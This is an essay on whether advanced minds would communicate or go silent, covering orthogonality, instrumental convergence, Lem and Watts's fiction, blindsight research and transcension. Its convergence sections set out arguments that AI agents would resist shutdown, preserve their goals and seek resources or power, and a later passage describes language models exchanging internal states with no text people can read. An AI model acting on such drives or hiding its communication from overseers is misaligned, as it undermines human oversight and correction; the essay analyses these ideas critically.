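Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants. Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, for example, assumes that facts about the value of an action are reasons for or against it. On this view, a mind that sees nothing bad about agony is missing a fact, much like a mind that miscounts. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday.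 He seems irrational, although he makes no mistake about what will happen or how to get what he wants.

Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational but still intelligent, because he plans faultlessly. The best realist answer is that intelligence can't be separated so neatly from rationality. A good scientist treats evidence as a reason to believe something whether or not she wants it to be true. If general intelligence includes responding to reasons for belief, it would be odd if it never included responding to reasons for action.

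Evolution and training favour sensitivity to evidence much more reliably than sensitivity to other people's suffering, because a mind that ignores evidence will fail at nearly everything it tries, while one that ignores suffering may do very well. A mind could also recognise moral facts without caring about them, as a con artist knows that the victims suffer. Moral realists may be right about what minds ought to want, but it wouldn't follow that every intelligent mind wants it. Still, anyone who finds realism plausible should expect somewhat more agreement among old civilisations than Bostrom does.

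### Three minds with different goals

Instrumental goals might not vary freely even if final goals do. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost any advanced AI will try to protect itself, keep its goals, acquire resources and improve itself. Omohundro calls these drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's more general instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

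To test whether being intelligent settles what a mind wants, we can imagine three minds. The Prover wants as many theorems as possible to be proved. The Artist wants to keep making art inside a private simulation. The Warden wants a particular forest to stay as it is.

All three usually have a reason to survive, since a mind that no longer exists can't work toward what it wants. But the Prover doesn't care who proves the theorems, so it could accept a better replacement. It could also make copies of itself and spread them out. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that such a mind would still want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. The Artist wants to make the art itself, so no replacement will do. The Warden should switch itself off if heat from its machinery starts to kill the trees.

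They also have reason to keep their final goals, and the Warden has the most to lose. The Prover's old theorems would remain proved even if it lost interest in mathematics, but if the Warden lost interest for one year, loggers could destroy a forest it had guarded for ten thousand years.

The Prover can always use more resources. Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet, including its people, into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. The Artist needs enough computing power for its simulation, and perhaps more for a larger one. Bostrom argues that even a mind that cares only about one small region of space would have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, to build defences and work out the best use of the region. A mind that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking forever that it had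 made them properly. But the region and paperclip examples both assume that gathering extra resources has almost no downside. It can have a serious one for the Warden, because a mine next to the forest would defeat its purpose.

Better thinking helps the Prover most directly. The Warden needs to predict fires and pests, but after a certain point, clearing firebreaks would help it more than further improving its thinking. Bostrom allows for such cases, and notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

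The three minds differ most in how much contact they need with the outside world. The Warden must keep watching a real forest. The Prover needs energy and hardware, but hardly any information about the world. The Artist needs even less, though something must still watch for dangers such as a comet hitting the machine that runs its simulation.

### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make convergence precise. They describe a world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and study agents that collect as much reward as possible.

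Suppose a robot must choose between a path to permanent shutdown and a path to a room with two places where it can stay forever. If it maximizes its average reward over an endless future, it will go wherever the reward is highest. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two places. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other four. If the room had 99 places and the rewards ran from 1 to 100, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99% of assignments.

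Turner and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for any set of rewards if the world has certain symmetries. Their theorems cover only optimal agents in finite worlds, and they acknowledge that even superhuman systems trained on complicated tasks are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we learn little about any actual agent by counting reassigned rewards. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have become one, because values acquired through upbringing or training aren't assigned at random.

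Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most assignments of reward favour going there and staying. We could avoid this conclusion by saying that a sensible agent would see the states in Dreamland as much alike, but then we would no longer be counting states, and we could not use the count to show that agents avoid shutdown.

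Dreamland is a good objection to the counting argument. It also shows that an agent can keep its options open without contact with the outside world, since a rich enough inner world offers plenty of options. The Warden would never go in, because its forest isn't there, but we know that only because we know what the Warden wants.

### What random desires favour

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) starts by separating the claim that something is useful to have from the claim that it is worth pursuing, which Bostrom conflates. Gallow could achieve more as a billionaire, for instance, but doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time.

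Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Every complete way the world could turn out gets a random score for how much Sia likes it. The scores are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected score. In a one-off choice between any two acts, such as gathering resources and dancing the Macarena, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, because for every set of desires that favours one act, there is an equally likely set that favours the other.

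Gallow finds three biases when a decision has more options or several stages. One is that Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts have certain results and a third has a 50% chance of each of two other results. If the scores of all four results follow the same bell curve, the third act comes out best about 30% of the time and the others about 35% each, because the average of two random scores tends to be middling.

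Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose prize A or prize B, or change them now so that she is certain to choose A. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping her desires. In the simplest case, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

Finally, Sia favours acts that allow more choices later. If she can take the first of five prizes or wait for one of the others, she will wait about 80% of the time. This isn't a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, she can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she gets the same choice again. Random desires usually favour playing, because more possible futures follow from playing than from stopping.

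Knowing how much Sia likes a world with a million theorems doesn't help us predict how much she likes the same world with one more leaf on a tree. The Prover, by contrast, prefers worlds with more theorems, and many ways to get more theorems require computers. Gallow's proofs are a good argument against deriving all of Bostrom's instrumental goals without assuming anything about what a mind wants, but they are less relevant to minds with recognisable projects. In an online exchange with critics, Gallow asked what a better way of assigning probabilities to desires would be. This is a fair challenge, since nobody has a list of the projects that minds might have.

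*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the convergence thesis. It measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that the agent can bring about. An agent with random preferences is more likely to choose one position over another if the first allows everything the second does and more. Survival is usually such a position, because a living agent can get roughly the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. So is having free information, because an agent can always ignore it.

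Tarsney and Gallow can both be right because they study different agents. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care about how she reaches them, so for her no position offers all the outcomes that another does.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that fears one disaster and is happy with anything else should choose the first position, because it can rule out the disaster. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else should choose the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2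 instead of 1/3.

Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour best when an agent could get almost absolute power, since it could then bring about nearly anything it wanted. Convergence predicts much less when an agent has many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and may mean giving up a quiet private life. A civilisation alone in its part of the Galaxy may be closer to the first case than one with neighbours.

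### Must a mind keep its goals?

Bostrom and Gallow agree that minds will often try to keep their final goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will stop wanting to unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she leaves the wall unfinished on the second day, but by then she no longer wants it blue, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

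In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but chooses something that will prevent it. This seems right for any mind that judges the future by its present goals. A co-author answered that they weren't predicting that AIs will change their goals, only arguing that doing so wouldn't be instrumentally irrational.

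People sometimes knowingly change their goals. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. He also notes that an agent might adopt a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others will trust it. We therefore can't assume that a million-year-old mind still has its original goals.

If a mind has lasting aims, and its actions affect whether it achieves them, it usually has reason to keep its abilities and enough access to the world to use them. The Artist may need little more than a power supply and a warning system for comets, while the Warden needs to watch the forest every day. We can't tell from intelligence alone which of them an advanced mind would resemble.

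## Would an advanced mind stop communicating?

An old civilisation might seem silent because we can't understand its messages, it doesn't recognise us as anyone to talk to, it doesn't want to talk, or it has no need for language, even among its own members. People who expect advanced minds to fall silent often treat these four explanations as one, although any of them can be true without the others. For example, nobody can translate the calls of sperm whales, but the whales do call to each other. A monk under a vow of silence understands his visitors and chooses not to answer them.

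A civilisation with no use for language would send no messages, which could help explain Fermi's paradox, though we might still detect its machines. A civilisation that ignored us, or that we couldn't understand, could still send many signals to its own colonies, and we would have to explain why we haven't detected any.

### Three failed contacts in Lem's novels

In Stanisław Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968), American scientists on a secret project study a repeating stream of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Early in the novel, someone sells recordings of the stream as tables of random numbers, until a customer complains that the numbers repeat. The scientists use a small part of the stream as a recipe for a strange substance, but they never learn what the rest means, and some come to suspect that nobody sent it. Their partial success proves little, since a creature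 can benefit from a message without reading it, as silverfish do when they eat the paste in old books.

The ocean in *Solaris* seems to notice people. After the scientists bombard it with X-rays, each of them receives a visitor that the ocean has apparently made from a memory. The psychologist Kris Kelvin gets his dead wife, who doesn't know she is a copy. The visitors could be a gift, an experiment or an attempt to talk, and nobody can find out which. When the scientists beam a recording of Kelvin's brain activity into the ocean, the visitors stop coming, which might be an answer. The ocean is Lem's best example of a mind with no use for language, because it lives alone, whereas the members of a civilisation have to coordinate somehow.

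In *Fiasco* (1986), Lem describes a "window of contact", the period after a civilisation has developed the technology to talk to others and before it has changed so much that they no longer have anything to say to each other. An expedition from Earth reaches the planet Quinta inside its window, but the inhabitants are in an arms race and don't respond as the humans hope. The humans try to force a reply, at one point by shattering the planet's moon, and eventually attack Quinta itself. The Quintans may have understood the humans well enough but not wanted to talk.

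*On the detectability of intelligent civilizations in the galaxy* (Đurić and Field, 2003) argues for a similar window. It compares contact across a wide evolutionary gap to humans trying to communicate with lower primates. Suppose the Galaxy has had a million civilisations, which arose at a steady rate over 10 billion years, and each stays open to contact for a million years. Only about a hundred would be open at any one time, and Đurić and Field calculate that they would be more than 5,000 light years apart on average. A question and its answer would then take over 10,000 years, which leaves time for fewer than a hundred exchanges before the window closes.

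An older civilisation need not lose the ability to communicate with younger ones. Adults talk to three-year-olds, and scholars read Sumerian, which nobody has spoken at home for about 4,000 years. A civilisation that remembers its own past could presumably still address less advanced minds, so if it doesn't, unwillingness is a likelier reason than inability.

### Minds that fail to notice each other

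Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, accept that aliens who reached us would have to be more intelligent than we are, because they would have built better spacecraft. They deny that a greater intelligence must contain ours as an earlier stage, so the aliens might not understand us or even recognise us as intelligent. We rank fish low on a scale that we devised ourselves, and aliens might do the same to us. They could look at our cities, our broadcasts and even our equations without seeing the work of an intelligent species.

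Szocik and Abylkasymova expect such a difference partly because they think human intelligence evolved to make up for a weakness. People have no claws or armour, so they had to use their wits to solve many problems that other animals solve with their bodies. A species with better natural defences might have developed a different kind of intelligence for different purposes.

A more capable mind doesn't necessarily understand less capable ones. AlphaZero plays far better chess than any person, but that doesn't give it any insight into why beginners bring the queen out too early. The argument that aliens might not recognise our mathematics is harder to accept, because it starts by assuming that they build starships. Aliens that build starships have to navigate, so they need something that serves the same purpose as arithmetic, even if they don't regard arithmetic as a sign of intelligence.

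The aliens would also notice things that need explaining. In the 1990s, divers off southern Japan found large patterned circles on the sandy seabed. The circles remained a mystery until researchers found that a small pufferfish makes them. People could tell that something had made the circles without believing that fish were intelligent. Aliens who study planets might decide that we aren't intelligent, but they would probably still wonder what was producing Earth's radio signals.

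Szocik and Abylkasymova think that it could be good for us if extraterrestrials didn't recognise our intelligence, since they wouldn't destroy us as a rival. But visitors might still kill us by accident, as people tread on insects, or deliberately destroy all life on Earth in case it later evolved into a threat. Their failure to recognise us also wouldn't explain why the sky is quiet, because a civilisation that ignored us could still produce signals we'd detect, just as people use sonar in the sea without trying to talk to fish.

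Rakić (2024), in *A non-anthropocentric solution to the Fermi paradox*, suggests instead that we can't perceive other beings. A worm feels the effects of what people do without perceiving people as they are. Similarly, beings more or less intelligent than us may live all around us, perhaps in dimensions of space or time we can't access.

This is possible, but instruments can detect things that our senses can't, such as neutrinos and radio waves. If the hidden beings affect nothing that any instrument could measure, no observation could be evidence for or against their existence. Rakić also argues that, because there are so many stars, superintelligent beings almost certainly exist. But that argument supports the existence of beings that evolved on planets out of ordinary matter, and we would expect to see those.

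### Why an efficient message looks like noise

A civilisation could also be talking constantly in signals that we mistake for noise. Imagine a weather station on a planet where half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy, an eighth rainy and an eighth snowy, in no particular order. The station could report each day with two digits: 00 for sun, 01 for cloud, 10 for rain and 11 for snow. An eavesdropper who didn't know the code would still notice that about 69% of the digits were zeros, which coin tosses would be very unlikely to produce.

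To send fewer digits, the station can give common weather a shorter code: 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. It then sends 1.75 digits a day on average, and no code can do better. Each digit is now equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it, so the eavesdropper can't tell the reports from coin tosses. The most efficient code looks random because any remaining pattern would let a receiver partly predict the next digit, and the station would waste effort sending what the receiver could have predicted.

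Claude Shannon worked out the theory of efficient communication in the 1940s, and Lachmann, Newman and Moore extended it to light and radio waves in *The Physical Limits of Communication* (2004). A sender with a fixed amount of energy per second conveys the most information by using every arrangement of photons that this energy allows. A warm object also runs through all the arrangements its energy allows, so its glow, called black-body radiation, has the same spectrum as the message. To anyone without the code, a perfectly efficient message looks just like this radiation, which is roughly what stars give off.

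If the transmitter and receiver have areas A and B and are a distance d apart, and the sender uses power P, the highest possible rate is proportional to

(AB/d²)^(1/4) × P^(3/4).

Doubling the power raises the maximum transmission rate by only about 68%. With one watt of power and a transmitter and receiver one metre apart, each with an area of one square metre, the maximum is about 1.6 × 10²¹ bits per second.

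Lachmann and colleagues call this a thought experiment because they calculate the limit without showing how to reach it. Their result also requires a receiver that can record exactly where or at what angle each photon arrives. If the receiver records only energy, timing and polarisation, the most efficient signal has a different spectrum, which is easy to tell from a star's. The same is true if the sender is broadcasting and doesn't know where the receivers are. So their result helps to explain how we could overlook a beam between two alien stations, but not how we could overlook a broadcast.

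The short weather code is also fragile. It turns sun, cloud, rain, sun into 0101100. If interference changes the first digit, the receiver gets 1101100, which means rain, rain, sun, so the number of days is wrong too. The station can guard against this by sending every digit three times, so that the receiver can go by the majority if one copy is wrong. An eavesdropper would soon notice that nearly every group of three digits was 000 or 111. If the digits came from coin tosses, a hundred groups would all be 000 or 111 less than once in 10⁶⁰ tries.

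There are less wasteful ways to correct errors. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes Shannon's theorem that some code can carry a message almost without error however noisy the channel is, as long as the sender stays below a maximum rate that depends on the noise. The best of these codes use complicated checks that a stranger would struggle to spot, so a signal can be well protected against errors and still look random. A sender who wants strangers to understand the message has to add redundancy that is easy to find.

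The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed a language on this principle in *Lincos* (1960). The listener first hears five pulses, an unfamiliar signal and three pulses, then seven pulses, the same signal and two pulses, and so on, until it works out that the signal means "is greater than". Equality, addition and logic follow. Freudenthal then introduces imaginary characters who talk to each other. One sets a problem, another answers it, and the first responds with a word for "good" or "bad". He hoped to get from arithmetic to behaviour this way, and then to space, motion and mass.

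Lincos depends on Minsky's view that aliens will share our arithmetic. If they do, arithmetic provides the stock of shared beliefs that Davidson thought every translator needs. The step from arithmetic to behaviour is riskier, because a listener that had never judged anybody's conduct might think that "good" and "bad" were two more words for "true" and "false".

### Intelligence without consciousness in *Blindsight*

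In *Blindsight* (2006), Peter Watts, a novelist who trained as a marine biologist, describes aliens that have no consciousness. A human crew meets an enormous alien structure that calls itself Rorschach and speaks fluent English. The ship's linguist decides that it doesn't understand the language. She insults it obscenely and it isn't offended, though it later threatens her by name. She thinks it is only following rules for English that it worked out by observing human languages.

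The crew call Rorschach a Chinese Room, after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese notes by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand them. The novel's narrator gives a standard reply, that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. If this is right, the crew can't conclude that Rorschach understands nothing just because it follows rules. Its failure to take offence is also poor evidence, since a person can understand an insult without taking offence.

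Understanding and consciousness are also different. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's ideas to language models. Luhmann held that communication is complete only when the receiver understands, but that consciousness is not part of communication and can only prompt it. On this view, a lack of consciousness alone wouldn't stop Rorschach from communicating.

The creatures inside Rorschach, which the crew call scramblers, solve hard problems and travel between the stars. The crew work out how human broadcasts might seem to them. A scrambler picks up a signal that is obviously the product of intelligence and works to decode it. It finds people talking about how much they enjoyed themselves or why others hate them, none of which it can use. It concludes that somebody designed the signal to waste its resources, so it treats the signal as a virus and its source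 as an enemy.

The argument needs four premises.

1. A mind can be highly intelligent without being conscious.
2. Consciousness costs more than it is worth, so most intelligent species do without it.
3. Talk about oneself and one's feelings is useless to a mind without consciousness.
4. Such a mind will treat a signal that is costly to decode and useless to it as an attack.

In his notes to the novel, Watts calls it just a thought experiment. He thinks that people who believe the benefits of consciousness must outweigh its drawbacks are probably right, and says he hopes they are.

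### What blindsight patients can and can't do

The novel takes its title from a real condition that seems to support the first premise. In the 1960s, surgeons removed the main visual area of the brain from a monkey named Helen, and she appeared completely blind. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, recalls sitting with her and offering her treats for trying to use her eyes. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts. A human patient, DB, insisted that he saw nothing on one side after brain surgery, but when researchers persuaded him to guess, he could often tell an object's position and shape.

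Researchers still disagree about whether blindsight patients see without any consciousness. Some may have a faint experience that they hesitate to call seeing. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, got the usual blindsight results from a patient called GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR's vision was conscious but severely degraded. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, report that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose between four answers, from no experience to a clear one, instead of only "seen" and "not seen". They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated blindsight, not that it is impossible. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025), all eight patients reported at least occasional experiences in the blind part of their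 vision, and four did so often.

There is also evidence that some of this vision really is unconscious. Derrien, Garric and colleagues note in *The nature of blindsight* (2022) that patients are better at choosing between two alternatives than at saying whether anything is there, even after statistical corrections. Patients' caution about saying they "see" something can't easily explain this difference. But unconscious vision also seems to be inflexible. A patient called GY could make correct judgements about things he wasn't aware of, but when researchers asked him to give the opposite answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left, he did no better than chance. If he could have used the information freely, he could have just reversed his guess.

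Blindsight gives Watts's first premise little support. Either the patients are faintly conscious of what they see, or they can't use the information flexibly, as a highly intelligent mind would have to. But blindsight doesn't refute the premise either, because the patients have lost a large part of their visual system as well as their experience of seeing, and we can't tell which loss makes them inflexible. An alien brain might also be organised differently. AI systems support the premise better, since they can prove theorems and hold conversations, and many people doubt that they feel anything. But nobody knows how to tell whether they do.

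### Is consciousness worth its cost?

Later research has weakened some of Watts's evidence that consciousness is more of a burden than a benefit. He welcomed a 2006 study led by Ap Dijksterhuis, in which people who were distracted before choosing between cars with many features chose better than people who thought carefully. In *On Making the Right Choice* (2015), Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people, combined the results of earlier experiments, and found no reliable advantage for distraction.

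Watts also cites an experiment in which fruit flies that were good at learning competed less well for food than slower learners. As he admits, this shows a disadvantage of intelligence, not of consciousness. His comparison of apes is no stronger. Orangutans recognise themselves in mirrors more reliably than chimpanzees, although chimpanzees have larger brains for their size, so he wonders whether species lose self-awareness as they become more intelligent. He notes that humans don't fit this pattern.

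Humphrey thinks consciousness has a use. He partly agrees with Watts, because he believes most animals get by without conscious sensations, much as blindsight patients do. But blindsight patients don't feel that their seeing has anything to do with them. Humphrey argues that sensations gave our ancestors a sense of self and helped them understand others by imagining themselves in their place. Watts had already argued that an animal can track the intentions of others without reflecting on itself. Even if he is right, such an animal may do this less well than one that does reflect on itself.

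### Why a scrambler would need a word for "I"

The scramblers in the novel don't keep track of their own thinking, in addition to lacking experience. Watts writes that "no other circuitry monitors" their strategies. Intelligence is much harder to combine with a lack of self-monitoring than with a lack of experience. When you turn your eyes, the image of the room slides across your retinas, and your brain uses a copy of the command it sent to your eye muscles to work out that you moved and the room didn't. A robot fetching a box from a high shelf has to know how far its arm reaches, and if it doesn't know which box to take, it has to represent that gap in its knowledge before it can decide to ask.

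A mind that represents its own body, abilities and knowledge has a self-model. Richens and colleagues proved that agents with long-term goals must have learned what their own actions do, which supports part of this case. Helen's behaviour suggests why knowing one's own abilities is also useful. When upset or frightened, she stumbled about as if she were in the dark again, and Humphrey suspected that she doubted she could see.

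A self-model doesn't obviously require experience. A phone tracks its battery level and dims its screen when the charge runs low, and few people think it feels anything. But Kim and Chong favour theories in which consciousness is the brain's model of its own representations. If such a theory is right, a scrambler with a good enough self-model would be conscious.

In either case, scramblers should be able to understand some statements that speakers make about themselves. A scrambler that couldn't reach a tool would need some way to tell another scrambler, and "I can't reach it" is such a statement. Talk about feelings is also useful because it helps to predict what people will do. Language models learn to predict such talk from human text, whether or not they feel anything. In the novel, one scrambler hides from the crew by moving only when their eyes can't register the movement. A creature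 that can model human vision that precisely should be able to learn something from the sentence "They hate us for our freedom".

Watts's last premise is weak too. The scramblers assume that human radio signals are meant for them, when they have only overheard people talking to each other. Scramblers exchange signals among themselves, so they should understand that a message can be meant for someone else. Ignoring the signals would also take much less effort than a war. The linguist herself never fully accepts the theory.

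*Blindsight* is therefore a better argument that aliens might misjudge us than that they would stop communicating. The scramblers have a language that they hide from the crew and use to pass on useful information.

### Reasons to keep talking

However intelligent a mind is, it can't know what has just happened somewhere else unless that information reaches it. A civilisation that sends out probes needs their reports, and members who specialise need to tell each other what they have done. Without sharing knowledge, a species couldn't develop the cumulative culture it needs to become advanced.

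Civilisations could gain from trading knowledge. Suppose a fast civilisation needs 10 years of work to prove a certain theorem and 20 to map a cluster of stars, while a slow one needs 60 and 30. Both want the theorem and the map. Working alone, the fast one would spend 30 years and the slow one 90. If the fast one proves the theorem, the slow one makes the map, and they send each other copies, the fast one spends only 10 years and the slow one 30. So the fast civilisation benefits even though it is better at both jobs.

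But if they are 100 light years apart, the fast civilisation has to wait at least 130 years for a map it could have made in 20. Interstellar trade saves work rather than time, so it suits things nobody needs soon.

Some civilisations may still not want to talk to strangers, either because they fear them or because, like the Warden with its forest, they have nothing to gain from visitors. But Science Meets Religion's *Where are the extraterrestrial civilizations?* makes a good objection to the idea that aliens find us too primitive to be interesting. It is hard to believe that every individual in every civilisation feels that way. If 99.99% of a population of 10 billion did, a million individuals still would not.

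This objection is weaker if old civilisations tend to merge into single minds, because each would have only one opinion about us. A single mind might also give up language in the ordinary sense, since it could copy a memory from one part of itself to another. But if it stretched across several stars, messages between its parts would take years. The parts would learn different things in the meantime and would still have to exchange updates, whether or not we call those updates language.

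### The codes that machines invent

To study how languages begin, researchers often have two neural networks play a game. One receives an object as input and sends symbols that have no meaning at first. The other must identify the object from those symbols, and both get a reward if it succeeds.

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Satwik Kottur and colleagues had two networks play a communication game about 64 objects that differed in shape, colour and style. When the network that saw the object had a large enough vocabulary, it gave each object its own word. The pair did very well at the game but had no word for "red" and no way to describe a new object. They began to use separate words for separate properties only when the researchers restricted that network's vocabulary and memory. This fits Minsky's idea that limits lead minds to divide the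 world into reusable parts.

People tend to use short words for common things. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that their neural networks used the longest messages for the most common inputs. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker had no incentive to keep them short. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the networks began to use shorter messages for common inputs. An alien code would therefore come to look like noise only if its users had a reason to be brief. They probably would, because sending signals between stars takes a lot of energy.

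Language models start with human language, but they can also develop other codes. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues had pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs play a game with invented words. All three kinds learned to communicate reliably. The model pairs developed vocabularies that differed subtly from those of the human pairs, while the mixed pairs developed vocabularies closer to the human ones.

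Models can also communicate without words. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert one language model's internal states into a form that another model could use directly, with no text for a person to read. This was about twice as fast as exchanging text and gave somewhat more accurate answers.

In all these experiments, the form of communication changed, but the agents kept communicating. They did so partly because the researchers told them to, so the experiments can't show whether a mind would choose to communicate if nobody asked it to.

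## Would an advanced mind withdraw into simulation?

A civilisation could seem silent to us if its members all lived in the same simulated world and talked only to each other. If nearly every old civilisation became like the Artist, the imaginary mind that makes art in a private simulation, the Galaxy could look empty to us even if it were full of minds.

Writers have proposed several reasons why an advanced mind might withdraw into simulation. Such minds might prefer the pleasure of a simulated success to the effort of a real one. They might shrink into ever denser computers because these are more efficient. Or they might shut out a universe they can no longer keep up with.

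### Addicted aliens

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) suggests that aliens get addicted to computer games rather than blowing themselves up. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but animals mostly pursue things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sweet food and attractive mates. Technology can imitate these things without providing their benefits, and the imitation is usually easier to produce. A soft drink is as sweet as fruit juice but has none of the nutrition, and filming a space adventure is much easier than colonising space. Miller calls this the Great Temptation. He thinks most intelligent species gradually go extinct as they put more of their resources into pleasure and less into raising children.

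The mechanism is real. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send electric pulses into certain parts of their own brains. Miller's evidence that humanity is heading the same way is weaker. He contrasts the inventions of about 1900, such as cars and aeroplanes, with the companies that received the most patents in 2005, such as IBM, Intel and Sony, and concludes that inventors have shifted their focus from physical reality to entertainment. But people also use computer chips to guide spacecraft and forecast the weather.

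Miller also explains why the temptation might not silence a species for long. If some people resist it and their children do too, their descendants will eventually populate the planet. Suppose 1% of a population of 10 billion resists, and each generation of resisters is 20% larger than the last. After 26 generations, or less than 800 years, there are more than 10 billion of them. Many children of strict parents rebel, so it would probably take longer, but even a delay of a hundred thousand years is short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

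### The transcension hypothesis

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart expects advanced minds to disappear because of their success rather than a weak will.

1. Living things change in two ways. Evolution is unpredictable and produces variety, while development follows a predictable course, which is why identical twins grow up so alike.
2. The universe also has processes of both kinds, so parts of its future are as predictable as the growth of an embryo.
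3. One predictable trend is that the most complex systems work on ever smaller scales of space, time, energy and matter.
4. Civilisations will follow this trend into "inner space", which means ever smaller and denser computing, and will end up in something like a black hole.
5. A civilisation that stays outside is a developmental failure, and such failures are very rare late in an organism's life. Sufficiently advanced civilisations therefore "invariably leave our universe".

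Novelists had already imagined similar exits. The Transmuters in Greg Egan's *Diaspora* leave our universe for others, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions that David Brin used black holes as escape routes in *Heaven's Reach* (1998).

Smart thinks black holes may be ideal for computing, harvesting energy and travelling forward in time. Travelling forward in time follows from Einstein's theory of gravity, because clocks near a black hole run slow. For a station hovering 1% farther from the centre than the black hole's edge, one year passes while ten pass far away. Smart hopes that civilisations could use such places to meet almost instantly, by their own clocks. But a rival that stayed far away would have ten years to think for each year that they experienced.

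The trend towards density is real in computing, since a phone now does more than a computer that once filled a room. But people responded by building billions of phones, rather than by using less computing. A civilisation with very dense computers could put them around every star it reached, so Smart needs to give another reason why it would stay in one place.

The word "invariably" depends on the comparison with biological development. Embryos develop reliably because they inherit genes that natural selection has tested over many generations, and identical twins turn out alike because they have the same genes. Civilisations on different planets share no genes. Smart answers that universes may reproduce, as several cosmologists have speculated, and that selection among them could have built in a course for civilisations to follow. Nobody has any evidence of such selection. Smart also points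 to pairs of similar stars, which develop alike through physics alone. But a civilisation, unlike a star, could learn what usually happens to others of its kind and choose to stay.

When Smart restated the hypothesis in a later essay, a reader suggested that development only looks reliable because defective embryos die early. Smart replied that mature organisms also have regulatory systems that make them more stable. That is true, but a failed embryo dies, while a civilisation that fails to transcend is still there. It is more like a cell that keeps dividing despite the body's signals to stop. Any one of the tens of trillions of cells in a human body can start a cancer. Cancer becomes more common with age, so not all developmental failures are rare late in life. If we take the analogy seriously, it gives us a reason to expect that a few civilisations would escape the pattern and spread.

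Smart makes predictions that astronomers could test. Young civilisations should all stop leaking radio signals as they mature. Planets with signs of life should also be scarcer in an inner ring of the Galaxy's habitable zone, where the oldest civilisations would already have left.

*The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) presents Fermi's paradox as a problem about what we can detect. It proposes that advanced civilisations have gone through an "unconstrained transcension", whereas in Smart's version the laws of development constrain them all to the same end. If such civilisations are undetectable, the empty sky isn't evidence for them, because it would look the same if they had never existed. Smart's version is more useful because observations could refute it.

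### Lem's third outcome

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem describes a civilisation that withdraws on purpose. He treats science as a channel that carries information from nature to society, and society widens the channel by adding scientists. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled every ten years but the number of discoveries only every thirty. In thirty years, eight times as many scientists make twice as many discoveries, so each discovery takes four times as many people. This can't continue, because society will eventually run out of people to recruit. Lem calls this limit the information barrier, and thinks large numbers of artificial scientists would only postpone it.

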